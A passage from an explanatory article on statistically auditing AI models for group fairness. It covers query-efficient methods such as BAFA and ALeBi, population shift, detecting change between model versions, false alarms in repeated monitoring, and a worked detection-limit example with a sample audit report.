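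| Model | Target error in AUC difference | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The headline 41-fold reduction in queries comes from the first row, where the bias was large and artificial. That figure is imprecise because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. For the commercial model, the reduction was about fivefold at the strict target and 1.4-fold at the looser one. BAFA was less accurate than random sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries to that model.

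Knowing when to stop testing is a more serious problem. Hartmann and colleagues could count the queries needed because they knew the true difference, but a real auditor has only the range between the two small models. This range contained the true difference at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech classifier, but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the mismatch between the small models and the much larger one under audit. The range missed by only about 0.01 on average, but the true difference was itself only 0.02 to 0.045. They advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

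BAFA reduces only the number of queries. It still needs the right answer and the group of every person in the pool, about 50,000 people in these tests, so it saves very little when the main expense is asking people about their religion or health. It also used 17 to 40 seconds of computing per query, so it makes most sense when the developer limits queries or charges a lot for them.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents ALeBi, a method for audits with more than two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor learns only how the model's decisions about them compare. The auditor starts with a set of possible patterns of unequal treatment, eliminates those that contradict the answers, and skips any query for which all the remaining patterns predict the same answer.

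They also prove a lower bound, which applies to every method that learns such a pattern from these comparisons, however cleverly it chooses its queries. If the final pattern may be wrong on a share ε of comparisons, the number of queries must be at least on the order of

max(*D*, min(*S*, 1/ε))

*D* measures how varied the possible patterns are. *S* is the size of the largest set of queries where one pattern fits the answers so far and, for each query in the set, an alternative pattern differs from it on that query and no other in the set. To rule out 50 such alternatives, the auditor has to make all 50 queries, because each answer that fits the first pattern rules out only one alternative. The 1/ε is there because the auditor can ignore alternatives that affect too few people to matter.

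If *S* and *D* are small, ALeBi comes close to this minimum. The number of queries random sampling needs grows with 1/ε², so at an error of 1% it could need something like 10,000 queries where ALeBi needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ajarra and Basu give no single figure for the reduction in queries. On three small datasets about reoffending, credit and students, ALeBi was generally more accurate after 1,000 queries than random sampling or trying to reconstruct the model, though reconstruction did better when it identified the model exactly.

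ALeBi's guarantee holds only if the true pattern is in the set the auditor starts with. An auditor may be able to specify such a set for a linear credit model, but nobody has shown how to do so for a large language model. The lower bound doesn't necessarily apply to an auditor who wants to know only the size of the gap, because different patterns can produce the same overall gap.

### When the users or the model change

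A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people in it. Suppose a chatbot reveals a health condition in 1% of conversations with people under 40 and 6% of those with older people. If 90% of the test participants are under 40, the audit will measure about 1.5%. If half of the chatbot's users are older, the true rate is 3.5%, and testing ten times as many people from the same source will only make the auditor more confident in the 1.5% estimate. The auditor can correct for this by giving older participants more weight, but only if the test includes enough of them and the auditor knows how users' ages are distributed. Otherwise, as Singh and colleagues say, the report should state its conclusions for the population the audit sampled.

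An audit result applies to the version of the model tested, so it may not hold after an update. Detecting a change in the gap between two groups is harder than detecting the gap itself, because the measurements of both versions contain chance error. With separate samples, detecting a five-point change takes about 3,100 people per group for each version. Testing both versions on the same people usually takes far fewer, which is a good reason for the developer to keep the old version.

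Regular monitoring brings back the problem of multiple tests. An auditor who tests a fair model every month at the 5% level, with a new sample each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Roy and colleagues tried a monitoring method designed to control false alarms. In their simulations, its errors depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease, so an alarm threshold that worked for one set of patients did not work for another.

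All of these calculations also assume that the audited party's system behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use.

### A detection limit an audit report could print

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model on 4,000 applicants, 400 of whom are labeled as members of a particular ethnic group. The model invites about half of all applicants to interview. The auditor tests five attributes in total. The labels are as unreliable as in the lending example, and their errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. The detection limit for this group depends on which of these facts the auditor takes into account.

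| What the calculation includes | Smallest gap found with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 7.4 points |
| Sample size and five attributes | 9.0 points |
| Sample size, five attributes and label errors | 12.9 points |

The first row uses the formula for unequal groups, solved for the gap. The second lowers the significance level from 5% to 1%, and the third divides by 0.7. Suppose the auditor then measures a gap of 3 points against the group. The 99% confidence interval runs from 3.8 points in the group's favor to 9.8 points against it, and correcting for label errors widens this to about 5 and 14. The auditor also reads 1,000 randomly chosen letters that the model wrote to applicants and finds no mention of ethnicity. The report could say:

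> The auditor tested version 3.1 of the hiring model in May 2026, using 4,000 people who had applied since January. The model invited members of the group to interview 3 percentage points less often than other applicants, a difference that was not statistically significant. After correction for label errors, the true gap could be from 14 points against the group to 5 points in its favor (99% confidence). The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. None of 1,000 randomly chosen letters mentioned ethnicity, so the rate for letters of this kind is at most 0.3% (95% confidence). The auditor did not test combinations of attributes or examine the model's internal states. These results may not apply to other applicants or to later versions of the model.
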